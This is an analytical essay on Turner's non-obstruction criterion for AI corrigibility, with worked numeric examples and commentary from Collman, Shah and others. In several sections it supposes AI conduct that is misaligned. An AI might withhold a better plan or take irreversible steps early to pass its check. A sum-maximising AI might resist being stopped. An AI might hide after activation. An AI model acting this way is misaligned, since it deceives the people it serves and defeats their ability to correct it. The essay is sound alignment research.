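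The first step of this argument is sound. Suppose 99% of hypothetical people are ordinary and try again with a probability of 0.5 after each failure, while the other 1% are persistent and try again with a probability of 0.99. After ten failures, the ordinary people still trying make up about 0.1% of the original population (0.99 × 0.5¹⁰), and the persistent people still trying make up about 0.9% (0.01 × 0.99¹⁰). Persistent people are then about 90% of those left.

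| Failures so far | Share of everyone still trying | Persistent people among those still trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 24% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.8% | more than 99.9% |

This matters if the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's attainable utilities. Suppose it can raise the attainable utility of either every ordinary person by 2 points or every persistent person by 3. With the original shares as weights, helping ordinary people is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and helping persistent people is worth 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. With the shares after ten failures as weights, the values are about 0.2 and 2.7, so the AI would switch to helping persistent people. This would happen only if the AI took its weights from those still trying. An AI that gave everyone equal weight at the start, and kept those weights, would go on helping ordinary people.

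Turner's rule does not weight goals. An AI must not obstruct a goal in S, whether 99% of hypothetical people have it or one in a million does. An AI that maximises a sum has a reason to focus on goals that are easy to satisfy, perhaps by giving cake to people who only want cake. Under Turner's rule, giving them more cake cannot make up for a loss to someone else.

If restarts are a nuisance, persistent people get less protection than others, because rebooting would have left them so much worse off that the AI has a lower standard to meet. But people who enjoy rebooting lose that pleasure when the machine starts the first time, so an AI with their goal in S would have to make up for it.

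The commenter was therefore right to doubt the argument, at least as an objection to Turner's rule. Favouritism could return if developers used the rule only to exclude bad policies and then chose among the rest by a weighted sum. But the favoured people could gain only what was left after the AI had protected every goal in S.

### Working out goals from behaviour

A comment on Collman's post suggests another way to think about S. Inverting the function pol gives all the goals that could have produced the behaviour we observe, and the AI would have to avoid obstructing any of them. The commenter thought that this approach depended mostly on pol. Whether it was better than maximising the average or the minimum across the goals would depend on exactly which goals the inversion gave.

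Suppose a woman takes the train to the coast every Saturday. She might go to swim, to see her sister or because she loves trains. Whichever her goal, the trip is worth 10 to her without an AI. An AI could replace the railway with a fast coach, which would make the trip worth 13 if she goes to swim, 13 if she goes to see her sister and 6 if she loves trains. The average would rise from 10 to about 10.7, so an AI that maximises the average brings in the coach. An AI that maximises the minimum keeps the railway, and non-obstruction forbids the change. Now suppose the line is closed one Saturday and she takes a bus just as cheerfully. If that rules out a love of trains, all three rules allow the coach.

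This method keeps S relevant to the person, but we need to know pol before we can use it to infer her goals from her behaviour. If the woman misses her train three weeks running, an AI that assumes she never makes mistakes will conclude that she no longer wants to go, while an AI that knows she sleeps through her alarm will not. The first AI is wrong about her goals because it is wrong about her abilities, and the rule may then stop protecting what she wants.

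The same commenter suggested that people could narrow the possibilities by telling the AI, as soon as it starts, that their goals are not on a spike. People who cared only about paperclips would not say this, so the AI can respond by spreading its help more evenly without taking anything away from those people. Turner's definition allows this because the AI's single policy can respond to what people say. The commenter added that the AI might not need to be told, because if people had wanted paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser was easy to build, they would not have built a non-obstructive AI.

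Collman replied that paperclips are probably outside S anyway. He was worried about spikes caused by people who misjudge what they want. Suppose a council has studied only the valley's farms and sincerely says that it wants what is good for the whole valley. This amounts to claiming that it has no blind spots, but the council would say the same thing whether or not it had overlooked the river.

### What stays the same when we imagine another goal?

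The remark about paperclips depends on what we hold fixed. Learning that a woman loves paperclips gives us evidence about her past, including which machines she probably built. But if we only imagine that she loves them, we can keep her past the same and change what she wants from today. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 30 degrees is evidence of a hot day, but not if someone painted the "30" on the dial.

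Turner's formula changes the goal in the second way. It compares the "on" and "off" situations at the moment of activation, and the AI's policy is the same for every P. The hypothetical paperclip lover therefore faces the AI that we built, with our skills and money, even if she would never have built it herself. The remark is evidence about which goals we have, and so about what to put in S, rather than an objection to the formula.

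When the past is held fixed, the rule gives little protection to goals that people have not yet acted on, even goals they would have become good at with practice. Suppose the woman has never played the cello. If she started wanting to play well today, her attainable utility for that goal might be 1. If she had always wanted to, she would have practised for twenty years, and it might be 8. An AI that destroyed every cello would lower her attainable utility by 1 in the first case and by 8 in the second. With a margin of 1, the rule would allow this in the first case.

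It is also unclear whether hypothetical people know what their goals are. Turner wants to protect many goals because we don't know our own, but he also expects people to act correctly on their goals because what they want is private information. Both can be true if people can recognise what they want without being able to describe it. For example, a couple may be unable to write down what makes a good house but still recognise a good one when they walk in.

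People's plans can fail to fit their goals if they recognise those goals too late. Collman gives the example of two goals, P and Q, that look the same to us for a long time. People then follow the same plan whichever goal they have, and that plan may work well for Q and badly for P. Turner suggests a possible theorem that, without some link between goals and behaviour, non-obstruction might be impossible for most goals. If P makes no difference to what people do, leaving them in control does not help them achieve P.

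### How well do people pursue their goals?

Turner describes pol(P) in slightly different ways. He calls it the human's "best plan" for a goal such as painting walls blue, and he told Collman to imagine people trying their hardest. He also says that an analysis of corrigibility that ignored people's cognitive abilities would be obviously flawed. These descriptions are compatible, because a person's best plan may be a bad one. But Collman thinks the difference between trying hard and doing well causes problems for the criterion.

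If we assume that people are skilful, the rule guarantees nothing for real people who make mistakes. An AI could then follow a policy under which people do well if they act skilfully and suffer arbitrarily severe consequences if they don't. Collman compares this to putting people on a knife-edge between chasms and blaming them when they fall.

Suppose a goal requires twenty decisions, and people get each one right 98% of the time. Without the AI, they get 10 points if they make no mistakes and 9 if they make any. With the AI, they get 12 if they make no mistakes and 0 if they make any. People who never make mistakes gain 2 points from the AI, so it passes if pol describes such people. But at 98% accuracy, people get all twenty right only about 67% of the time. They average about 9.7 points without the AI and about 8.0 with it, so the AI obstructs them.

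The money that the AI in Turner's example hands out before it shuts itself off can backfire. Collman imagines someone who wants fewer blue walls but plans with faulty software. A hidden step takes the absolute value of a number, which turns −5 into 5, so the software works towards more blue walls. She would have got 2 extra blue walls with her own savings, but gets 50 with the AI's money.

Turner answered that he had only meant to give an example, not to claim that money helps people whatever they do with it. He added that if people are bad enough at pursuing a goal, even a literally corrigible AI won't lead to good outcomes. This is a fair defence of his main claim, because corrigibility gives people more influence through the AI, and someone with faulty software can misuse influence as easily as money. But it doesn't show that we can leave mistakes out of pol, since whether the gift helps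 or harms her depends on whether we include the faulty software.

If we make pol realistic instead, the baseline includes people's mistakes. Suppose a village unknowingly drinks from a contaminated well. Its attainable utility for good health is 4, but would be 9 if the villagers knew. An AI that knows about the well and says nothing leaves them at 4, so it satisfies non-obstruction. Collman thinks mistakes like this are too important to set aside. If people could reliably pursue whatever goal they had, he argues, there would be no alignment problem, since they would never build a catastrophic AI by accident.

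A realistic pol still seems to me the better choice. The criterion guarantees only that switching the AI on won't make people worse off, and that guarantee is meaningless if the calculation assumes people much more capable than those who will live with the AI. The drawback of a realistic pol is that the AI may leave bad situations as they are.

One improvement would be to require the AI to pass for people with a range of abilities, from careless to careful. The AI in the example with twenty decisions would then fail for everyone who gets less than about 99% of decisions right. Turner similarly suggests that an AI could empower people even if they are fairly "dumb" and then let them take over. He expects this to be good unless people are more anti-rational than rational. The person with the faulty software is anti-rational about blue walls, because she does worse the more resources she has.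 No general gift of resources could pass for her, so even a wide range of abilities would have to leave some people out.

### If people knew everything the AI knows

Collman tried to solve the problem of the silent AI by changing the baseline. For each goal in S, people with the AI on should do at least as well as they would if the AI were off *and they had all its knowledge*. In the village, the standard rises from 4 to 9. An AI that says nothing about the well now fails the test, which removes a reason for it to hide information from people.

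He called this version "a bit patchy" when he proposed it and later came to think it wouldn't work. In his view, it amounts to telling the AI to assume that people are better informed than they are. The AI could then follow a policy that is safe for well-informed people and disastrous for everyone else, which is the same knife-edge problem as before. He thought such an assumption would avoid new problems only if it were true, even with the AI off.

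His objection applies if we imagine well-informed people on both sides of the inequality. But in his original wording, only the people in the "off" world have the extra knowledge. If the people in the "on" world stay as they are, knowledge they don't have can't count in the AI's favor, and the knife-edge disappears.

The standard may then be too high. Suppose the AI warns the whole village about the well, but only half the people believe it. Average attainable utility for good health rises from 4 to 6.5, but the AI still fails because the standard is 9. The standard also rises with the AI's own knowledge. A calculator contains little information, so it passes easily. An AI that knows a thousand times more than people do has to leave them as well off, for every goal in S, as if they had learned it all. This includes goals that nobody should pursue with that much knowledge. To use the fully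 informed baseline, a researcher would have to limit it to facts that people could understand and safely use.

### People without payoff functions

All of this assumes that a person has a definite payoff function, which Turner admits is unrealistic. Suppose a man prefers the mountains to the city, the sea to the mountains and the city to the sea. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the sea would need a higher number than the mountains, and therefore than the city, but also a lower number than the city. V is therefore undefined for him, so we can't say whether an AI has lowered it.

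Many people have gaps in their preferences. A woman may have no view on whether a quiet life in a village is better than a busy one in a city, even after careful thought. Turner's criterion can deal with her case better than an ordinary utility calculation can, because we don't have to decide which payoff function is really hers. We can put several into S, some that favour the village and some that favour the city, and require the AI to obstruct none of them. This method doesn't work for preferences that go round in a circle.

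Turner would then fall back on the version based on intent, but if there is no attainable utility to reduce, it is unclear what the AI would be trying to avoid. Perhaps it could act like a considerate guest, who tries to keep out of her hosts' way without assigning numbers to anything. That is reasonable to want from an AI, but it gives up the exact comparison that made non-obstruction easy to formalise.

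### Does the AI need to know our values after all?

Stuart Armstrong observed that the strongest protection against manipulation requires an AI to know or learn human values. Turner agrees and thinks his own account explains why. To avoid obstructing people through conversation, the AI must know which kinds of persuasion help them pursue their real goals and which exploit their weaknesses. This seems to undermine the hedge, which was attractive because nobody had to tell the AI what people want.

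A medical example shows how much the AI has to know. Suppose an operation is right for patients who mainly want to live longer and wrong for those who mainly want to avoid months in hospital. For either kind of patient, the correct choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. With no AI, patients of both kinds choose correctly 70% of the time. An AI can describe the operation by its survival rate, its death rate or both.

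| What the AI tells the patient | Attainable utility if long life matters most | Attainable utility if avoiding hospital matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is off | 7 | 7 |
| The survival rate only | 9 | 5 |
| The death rate only | 5 | 9 |
| Both rates | 8 | 8 |

Both statements are true, but giving only one rate obstructs one kind of patient. Giving both obstructs neither, so the AI doesn't need to know which kind of patient it is talking to. It does need to know what both kinds want and how each is likely to react. More generally, an AI that hedges doesn't have to identify our actual goal, but it still has to understand the goals in S and the people who might have them.

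Turner hopes that designers could do without some of this knowledge by building AIs that have little reason to manipulate people, or whose manipulation does little damage. He expects that AIs that empower people will often have this property. Such AIs would be less likely to give bad advice, but designers would still need figures like those in the table to show that an AI was non-obstructive.

### More than one person

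Turner's game has one human player, who will want either more blue walls or fewer. Opposite goals in S don't conflict there, because the player will have only one of them. If two real neighbours have opposite goals, painting a shared wall blue helps one at the other's expense.

A natural extension is to give each person their own attainable utility and require that nobody's falls. Turner sometimes talks this way, as when he describes AIs that maximise clicks on advertisements and make each individual's AU landscape a little worse. But the requirement becomes extremely strict when people compete. Suppose two candidates want the same job, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Each has an even chance, so each has an attainable utility of 5. Their attainable utilities must add up to 10, so an AI that raises one to 6 lowers the other to 4. To obstruct neither candidate, the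 AI must leave their chances exactly as they were.

Many useful inventions harm somebody in this way. A cheap cure for a disease obstructs a shareholder whose goal is to profit from the old treatment. We could leave the shareholder's goal out of S, but then choosing S would involve judging which people may lose, as well as guessing what one person might want. The people who benefit could also compensate those who lose, which would satisfy the rule if the shareholder wanted only money, but compensation would not help a doctor who wanted to be the one to discover the cure.

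The number of cases also grows quickly. If five people might each have any of ten goals, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations, and what each person can achieve depends on what the other four are trying to do.

The simplest alternative is to apply the rule only to the people who switch the AI on. Turner's suggestion to compare the AI with what "we, the designers" could achieve by our own power can be read this way. An AI could then satisfy the rule while taking land, work or political influence from everyone else, as long as its designers remained free to pursue any goal in S. Even a very broad S would not prevent this, because the rule would still protect only the designers' ability to pursue those goals.

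## Does forbidding any loss lock in people's mistakes?

Even the people whom Turner's rule protects may come to regret it. The rule applies to goals the standard that economists call a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An AI may raise attainable utility for some goals in S only if it doesn't lower attainable utility for any others. Joe Collman argued that an AI held to this standard would protect mistakes that people were about to make anyway. He said he might be confused, and Turner rejected part of the argument, but they eventually agreed that he had found a real problem.

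### How a mistake becomes a spike

Collman's argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. If people leave the AI off, they will probably still become very good at reshaping the world by other means.
2. They may use this ability to pursue a goal that is narrower than the one they really have.
3. Attainable utility with the AI off will then be very high for a few goals and much lower for the goals around them. In other words, the landscape will have spikes.
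4. At least one of these spikes will be inside S.
5. An AI that helps people with the surrounding goals will sometimes cost them a little at the top of the spike.
6. A non-obstructive AI may not lower attainable utility for any goal in S, however small the loss.
7. Therefore a non-obstructive AI has to preserve the spike, even if people will later wish it hadn't.

Collman defends the first three premises by asking why anyone worries about AI. If people were going to remain equally poor at pursuing every goal, the landscape would be flat and there would be little to fear. The usual worry is that they will become extremely powerful and aim at the wrong target. Premise 4 is also necessary, because if every spike were outside S, as the paperclip spike presumably is, the rule would only exclude outcomes even worse than the default. Collman thinks such a rule would still have some value.

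In his example, people release a powerful machine too early, and by mistake it builds a utopia for someone who loves the hairstyles of the 1980s. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The hairstyle lover loses a point in the last column because the best possible hairstyle utopia has to be started early.

| People's real goal | AI off | AI that improves the hairstyle utopia | AI that gets people to think first |
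|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s hairstyles | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Gardens | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Music | 30 | 40 | 90 |

Most people would choose the AI in the last column, but it obstructs the hairstyle lover, so only the AI in the middle column meets the criterion. Collman adds that even this AI is obstructive in the everyday sense, because it gets in the way of anyone who wants to change course.

He later said that one mistake affecting all of S was unlikely, and that he expected many narrow spikes instead. These could come from something that people forget to plan for. For example, a city's residents might have any of thirty goals. Under twenty-nine of them, health and company are worth up to 70 points and a dark night sky is worth up to 30. Under the last goal, health and company are worth up to 100 and the sky is worth nothing. The planners forget about the sky and put bright lamps on every street,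 which scores 100 under the last goal and 70 under the others. Slightly dimmer lamps would score about 99 under all thirty, but the strict rule forbids an AI to suggest them if the planners would follow the suggestion.

### When would an AI have to defend a spike?

Saying that an AI "has to" preserve the spike is a little too strong. An AI that does nothing after activation would normally satisfy the rule, and people would then make the same mistake they would have made without it. Strictly, the rule stops an AI from rescuing people at the hairstyle lover's expense. It requires the AI to defend the spike only if the AI stays active and people would otherwise change their minds.

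Collman thinks this could lead to unpleasant behaviour. Suppose people working with the AI would realise after ten years that they had been hasty and would abandon the hairstyle utopia. If the AI lets them, the hairstyle lover's attainable utility is below 100 from the start, so the AI fails at activation. If the AI stops them from changing course, they would do better at that moment with it off, so it fails then. It can pass both checks by taking irreversible steps before people realise their mistake, so that switching it off later would not help anybody.

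The second check depends on comparing the AI's effects with what would happen if we switched it off *now*. The stricter version of Turner's criterion seems to require a comparison with a world that never had the AI. In that world, people would have ended up with the hairstyle utopia anyway, so the AI could openly block them from changing course and still pass. Using that baseline therefore removes the AI's reason to act early but doesn't make people any freer to change course.

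Collman's case, in which AI X has to defend the future that AI Y made irreversible, has the same structure. AI Y creates the spike there, while people's own haste creates it in the hairstyle case, but a non-obstructive AI is not allowed to remove it in either case.

All this assumes that people cannot tell in time which goal they have. If they could, pol would give hairstyle lovers and gardeners different plans, and one AI policy could serve both. The hairstyle lovers would start early and get 100, and the gardeners would think first and get 90. The AI has to choose between them only if they behave the same way until it is too late.

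### The better plan that nobody may mention

Collman makes the same point with an example about information. People are unsure whether they want P or Q, and the two goals look the same to them for a long time. They follow a plan that is worth 100 if they want Q and 40 if they want P. The AI knows of another plan, worth 99 if they want Q and 95 if they want P. If the AI tells them about this plan, they will switch to it.

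Almost anyone in this position would want to know. If the two goals are equally likely, the new plan raises the expected payoff from 70 to 97. People lose 1 point if their goal is Q and gain 55 if it is P, so they should switch unless they are more than about 98% sure that they want Q. But people who want Q would also switch, because they don't know that they want it. Their attainable utility would fall from 100 to 99, so the strict rule forbids the AI to tell them.

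The software that turns a wish for fewer blue walls into a plan for more of them raises a similar difficulty. A helpful AI would tell its user to stop and fix the bug. But if the user wants more blue walls, the bug does no harm and fixing it causes a harmful delay, so a general warning obstructs that goal. The AI can avoid this by saying that the bug matters only to someone who wants fewer blue walls, which lets people who know which they want act accordingly. People who cannot tell P from Q could not use such a warning.

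An AI can also comply with the prohibition by making up the loss. If its help in carrying out the new plan raises the plan's value to 101 for Q and 97 for P, it may describe the plan freely. Collman accepts that some of his cases are harmless if the AI can help with either goal. The strict rule therefore restricts very capable AIs less, since they can help more. But the AI can't make up the loss at the top of a spike, if 100 is the most that anyone could ever get for Q.

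Collman puts his general objection in terms of two lists of impacts, with one number for each goal in S:

$$(+1,\,0,\,\ldots,\,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-1,\,+10,\,\ldots,\,+10)$$

The rule permits the changes on the left and forbids those on the right, although across ten goals the left-hand changes add up to +1 and the right-hand changes to +89. Collman thinks an AI with a reason to prefer the left-hand list is likely to cause trouble, almost whatever baseline we use to calculate the impacts.

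This is awkward for Turner because he wants to protect many goals as a hedge. A homeowner who buys insurance is worse off by the cost of the premium if her house never burns down, so she could never buy it if she accepted only changes that left her no worse off in every possible future. The new plan similarly protects people in case they want P, but it gives up one point of Q. The strict rule forbids that loss, even when people would accept it to hedge against their own ignorance.

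The strict rule does have the advantage of not requiring a common scale for different goals. We would need such a scale to say that ten gains of this kind outweigh one loss, and the designers might choose the wrong scale. The rule also stops anyone from excusing a large loss to one goal by overstating the gains to others.

### How much did Turner concede?

Turner agreed that non-obstruction preserves spikes inside S, and that we should want an AI to do better than that. In his view, the landscape gives only a *partial ordering* of AI designs. One design ranks above another if it does at least as well for every goal, but many pairs cannot be ranked. For example, the middle AI in the hairstyle case gives 100, 40 and 40, and the AI that gets people to think first gives 99, 90 and 90, so neither ranks above the other. Non-obstruction only requires a design to do at least as well as the switched-off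 world. Turner thought one of the simplest ways to do much better was to make people more capable in general.

He described this minimum as the best result for each goal from many mediocre AIs, each with a fixed goal. If three such AIs give (6, 1, 1), (1, 6, 1) and (1, 1, 6) for three goals, the minimum is (6, 6, 6). None of the three reaches that alone, and neither does an AI that does far better on one goal and gives (50, 1, 1). People can reach it without an AI because they choose what to do after deciding what they want.

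This defence works if the best designs all pass the test. In Collman's cases, the best design is an AI that gets people to think first, and it fails the test, so we would not find it by choosing the most helpful of the AIs that pass.

Turner denied that the landscape would be very spiky by default. He thought Collman's graph might misrepresent how the landscape works. Each point on the landscape comes from a separate imagined case in which people have a particular goal and try their hardest to achieve it. Nobody adds or averages these cases. A landscape is also different from a single outcome scored by many goals. If we score the hairstyle utopia by the goals of hairstyles, gardens and music, we might get 100, 30 and 30. But people who wanted gardens would presumably have planted them, and people who wanted music would have made it, so the landscape might be 100, 85 and 85.

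The landscape itself would be 100, 30 and 30 only if people built the hairstyle utopia whichever of the three goals they had. Turner found this odd, because civilisations would have to be good enough at controlling AI to avoid outright catastrophe, yet make the same strange mistake whatever they wanted. Collman replied that people can do their best and still fail catastrophically, and that he had meant exactly this kind of case, in which people with many different goals release the same machine too early.

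Adam Shimi offered another reason to expect a flat landscape. People might well pursue the wrong goals, but he saw no reason to expect them to do so more for some goals than for others, at least if all the goals were about equally hard to specify. Collman thought a flat landscape would still take a remarkable coincidence. People who aim for A might end up with B and get 70% of what they could have had, people who aim for B might end up with C and also get 70%, and so on through the whole set, but there is no reason to expect everyone to lose the same share.

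Neither side has measurements. Collman needs only one goal in S for which people would do better without the AI than under a plan that is better for nearly everyone. Turner would need there to be none among what may be thousands of goals, so some of these spikes probably exist. Their height is much less certain, and it determines whether the strict rule forbids a large improvement or only a trivial one.

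### Copying the winning strategy

Turner doubted large spikes mainly because of *strategy-stealing*, the idea that others can copy whatever one party does to gain influence and use it for their own ends. He expected this to hold well enough for people to find reasonable ways of pursuing many different goals, though he said his view of the criterion didn't depend on it.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The second player therefore cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could mark any square and then follow the same strategy, and both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

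*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies the idea to competition between people and AI. Christiano imagines that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. We might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things people like. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that divides people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group can expect as much influence as the AI, so people can expect to keep their 99%.

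Turner needs a version of this for one set of people with many possible goals. Someone who wants gardens and someone who wants concert halls both need money, allies and knowledge, and can acquire them in the same way. If acquiring them is most of the work of achieving either goal, attainable utility should be similar for both.

The copying may not always work. People may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to use it, and some strategies suit only some goals. For example, a ruthless party can credibly threaten to destroy things that everyone needs, while a cautious or altruistic one cannot. The ruthless party may win a larger share this way, even if nobody carries out the threat. Ruthless goals would then have higher attainable utility in the landscape than gentle ones.

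Some researchers also use "strategy-stealing" for a property of a single AI: being equally good at pursuing all the things people might want from it. Without this property, goals that are easy to specify prevail over the rest. For example, a school system might have software that is very good at raising exam marks but does little to encourage curiosity. People who want high marks might then have an attainable utility of 90, and those who want curious children might have 40, even though both groups have the same budget and are equally determined.

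Collman answered that strategy-stealing matters little if people can make serious mistakes, which seems right. Taylor's argument is about how much influence people get, and influence is only part of attainable utility. People could keep 99% of the world's resources and use them all to build brightly lit cities because they forgot about the stars. Strategy-stealing is a good reply to someone who predicts spikes because some goals make power easier to gain, but the spikes Collman describes come mostly from people's mistakes.

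### Would an older baseline remove the spikes?

Turner's other way to avoid spikes was to choose a baseline without them. He imagined people switching on a long series of AIs that maximise clicks on advertisements, each of which makes people slightly less able to pursue most of their goals. They then switch on a weak AI aligned with them, which barely helps. This last AI is non-obstructive compared with leaving it off, but people are still much worse off than they were at the beginning. Turner concluded that we should compare an AI with an ordinary state of affairs, such as the early twenty-first century, and that the baseline need not be a world in which this particular AI is off.

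Nobody had built a hairstyle utopia by the early twenty-first century, so a baseline of this kind would contain no such spike. But using it could mean blaming an AI for other machines' damage. Suppose people's attainable utility for keeping a garden was 10 before the advertising AIs and 4 after them, and the weak AI raises it to 4.2. Compared with the original 10, the weak AI appears to do harm. We could instead ask what it would have done in the original world, where Turner thinks it might have been much more useful. If it would have raised 10 to 13, it passes, but then we are judging it by its effect on a world where nobody will ever switch it on.

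Using an older baseline also does not alter Collman's two lists. Whatever the starting numbers, some change will probably set one goal back a little and help the others a great deal.

### Does it matter if no AI follows the rule?

Turner's broadest reply was that he had offered the criterion for analysis, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He also didn't see why an odd combination of AI and human behaviour should count against it, since he thought people in the real world are fairly reasonable in how they pursue the goals that matter.

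This does remove the motive from Collman's story, because an AI that hides the better plan, or hurries to make the hairstyle utopia permanent, is trying to pass a test.

The criterion still counts an AI as obstructive if it tells people about the plan worth 99 and 95, but not if it keeps quiet. If most people who want corrigible AI would prefer the one that speaks up, the strict inequality misdescribes what they want.

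### A margin of 2%

After talking it over, Collman and Turner agreed that the problem was real, and Turner suggested that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. Collman gave as an example a rule that the AI must leave people with at least 98% of what they could have had with it off, for every goal in S:

$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi^{AI})\;\ge\;0.98\times V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi^{AI})$$

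In the hairstyle example, the AI that gets people to think first now passes, since 99 is more than 98. The suggestion of dimmer street lamps also passes. The table applies both rules to the choice between P and Q, and to a further plan with a larger loss.

| Plan | Value for Q | Value for P | Average if P and Q are equally likely | Strict rule | 98% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present plan | 100 | 40 | 70 | Pass | Pass |
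| Cheap insurance | 99 | 95 | 97 | Fail | Pass |
| Expensive insurance | 80 | 95 | 87.5 | Fail | Fail |

The expensive plan loses 20 points if people want Q and gains 55 if they want P, so it is worth having if the chance of P is more than about 27%. The AI is still not allowed to mention it. The case of X and Y doesn't change either. If Y has made one goal worth 40, X is allowed to lower that to 39.2 but not to 25, even if that would more than double the value of all the others.

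Collman would have liked a formula for the margin that a given set S needs. He didn't mind if it was 0.01% or 0.001%, but he thought a margin of 80% would mean something strange was happening. In the table, the AI may describe the expensive plan only if the rule allows a loss of 20%. A margin that large would also let an AI reduce what people could achieve for any goal by a fifth, even if nobody benefited.

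He chose 2% partly to allow for a *long reflection*, in which people spend perhaps thousands of years deciding what they want before doing anything irreversible. He expected this to reduce attainable utility by quite a lot, but by less than 2%. Whether it does depends on the goal's time horizon. If people can enjoy the results equally in each of the next million years, waiting five thousand years loses 0.5% of the utility. If they have only a hundred thousand years, the same wait loses 5%. Someone who wants to see the hairstyle utopia in her own lifetime loses everything. If S includes goals with horizons as short as hers, a 2% margin does not permit a long reflection.

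A percentage has one advantage over the fixed margin in Turner's original definition, which is that multiplying all the payoffs for a goal by a thousand doesn't change the result, because the 98% threshold rises by the same factor. But the result now depends on where the scale has its zero. If we add 900 to every payoff for Q, the present plan is worth 1,000 and the expensive one 980, so a loss that was 20% becomes 2% and the expensive plan passes. Negative payoffs cause a worse problem. If people would get −100 with the AI off, 98% of that is −98, so the AI would have to improve their position to pass. Giving the worst possible outcome a payoff of 0 avoids negative numbers and gives every goal a definite zero.

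The more serious difficulty is that small losses multiply. If we recalculate the baseline before each decision, the AI may take 2% of whatever is left each time. After 20 decisions that all go against the same goal, people have

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

or about 67% of what they started with. After 35 decisions they have less than half. Every step passes, though the whole sequence would have failed if the AI had proposed it at once.

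One remedy is to make the margin smaller for each decision. To keep the total loss over 20 decisions below 2%, the loss from each must be no more than about 0.1%. But the plan worth 99 involves a 1% loss, so the AI would again have to keep quiet about it. The other remedy is to keep comparing the AI with the original switched-off world, so that the total loss never exceeds 2%, however many decisions there are. The AI could reveal two plans that each mean a 1% loss for Q, since 0.99² is just over 0.98, but revealing a third would break the rule unless the AI had made up some of the loss in the meantime.

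A fixed baseline is safer, because people can at least be sure that no protected goal will slowly disappear. It suits a few large decisions, such as whether to pause for reflection, but it suits an adviser less well, since good advice often leaves people somewhat worse off if they turn out not to have needed it.

### Adding up the whole landscape

Collman originally proposed something different. If S is well chosen, he thought, it would be better for the AI to maximise total attainable utility over the whole set:

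$$\max_{\pi^{AI}}\;\int_S V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi^{AI})\,dP$$

The integral adds up the height of the landscape across S. With a finite number of goals it is an ordinary sum.

This deals with all the cases above. The present plan for P and Q totals 140, the expensive plan 175 and the cheap one 194, so the AI reveals the cheap plan, or the expensive one if there is nothing better. It also chooses the right-hand list of impacts over the left-hand one. If there are ten goals in the case of X and Y, Y's future totals 40 + 9 × 11 = 139 and X's alternative totals 250, so X intervenes.

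But the total also depends on how we count goals. If S lists growing roses, growing tulips and growing dahlias as separate goals, gardening has three times the weight it would have had as one goal. This doesn't affect non-obstruction, because listing a goal three times only means checking it three times.

Collman later withdrew the proposal because he thought it missed the point and looked nothing like corrigibility. An example suggests why. Suppose an AI can raise nine goals from 80 to 95 each by lowering a tenth from 100 to 0. The total rises from 820 to 855, so the AI goes ahead. If people actually have the tenth goal, they lose everything and will naturally try to stop the AI. But their goal is only one of ten in the sum, so the AI has a reason to resist if letting them stop it would lower the total.

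## Is an AI that does not obstruct us also one we can correct?

An AI that maximises the total of people's attainable utilities may have a reason to resist when they try to stop it. Turner's inequality only compares payoffs, so it doesn't mention stopping or correcting an AI. He nevertheless offers it as the reason people want AI they can correct. If he is right, corrigible AIs should usually be non-obstructive.

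### Too fast to correct

Turner expects this because people who can correct an AI can change it as soon as it starts working against their goal, whichever goal in S they have. He makes one exception, for an AI that moves too fast. Suppose a family lets an AI trade with its savings. The AI stops within a second of being told to, but its strategy loses £1,000 a second and the family takes a minute to notice. The family loses about £60,000 even though the AI never resisted or manipulated anyone.

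Slow AIs can be exceptions too. Turner's AI that hurts one random person each day is corrigible, but even if people switch it off on the second morning, it has already hurt someone who would otherwise have been safe. Turner might answer that this AI isn't corrigible enough, because in his view an AI isn't satisfactorily corrigible if people lose a lot of value just by switching it on. But then his claim is partly true by definition, because he is measuring corrigibility by the loss that non-obstruction forbids.

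Turner doesn't think non-obstruction requires corrigibility. He imagines an AI that hides after activation, compensates people for the little energy it uses, and destroys itself once they have built a friendly AI. People can't correct this AI because they can't find it, but it doesn't leave anyone who wants to paint cars or bake cakes worse off. Turner is content with this result because he regards corrigibility as only a means to an end.

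### Does corrigibility bring active help?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Turner's proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that corrigibility does more than keep people from being made worse off, because if an AI acts slowly enough, they can keep correcting it until it is useful to them. Turner answered that corrigibility in his sense leads to non-obstruction at best, and that the example of the fast AI shows it may not lead even to that.

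Shah cited a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which formally models one kind of misalignment. In that model, if the AI is correctable and moves slowly, people have a strategy that guarantees them a gain. If it is correctable and also limits its side effects, they can get as close as they like to the best possible result.

How fast an AI acts affects whether people can correct it in time. Suppose an AI replants a public garden to get as many flowers as possible, which is only part of what visitors enjoy. Its changes over four weeks are worth +3, +1, −2 and −5 to them. If visitors look every week and stop the AI once the garden gets worse, they end up 2 points ahead. If the AI does all the work in one night, they end up 3 points behind.

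The theorem shows that a good strategy exists, but non-obstruction depends on what people would actually do. Visitors who look only once a month also end up 3 points behind, even though the AI is slow and correctable. Turner agreed that the paper was relevant. He also agreed that some combination of corrigibility, slowness and a suitable environment probably leads to non-obstruction, and perhaps to actual benefit. He thought the missing conditions might include how intelligent people are and which goals are in S, and he wanted to work them out before relying on the result.

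Part of their disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigible". Some researchers follow Paul Christiano in using the word for a broader property, roughly that an AI leaves its user in control. Turner accepted that this property gives people more than non-obstruction does, but he suspected that it was the same as intent alignment.

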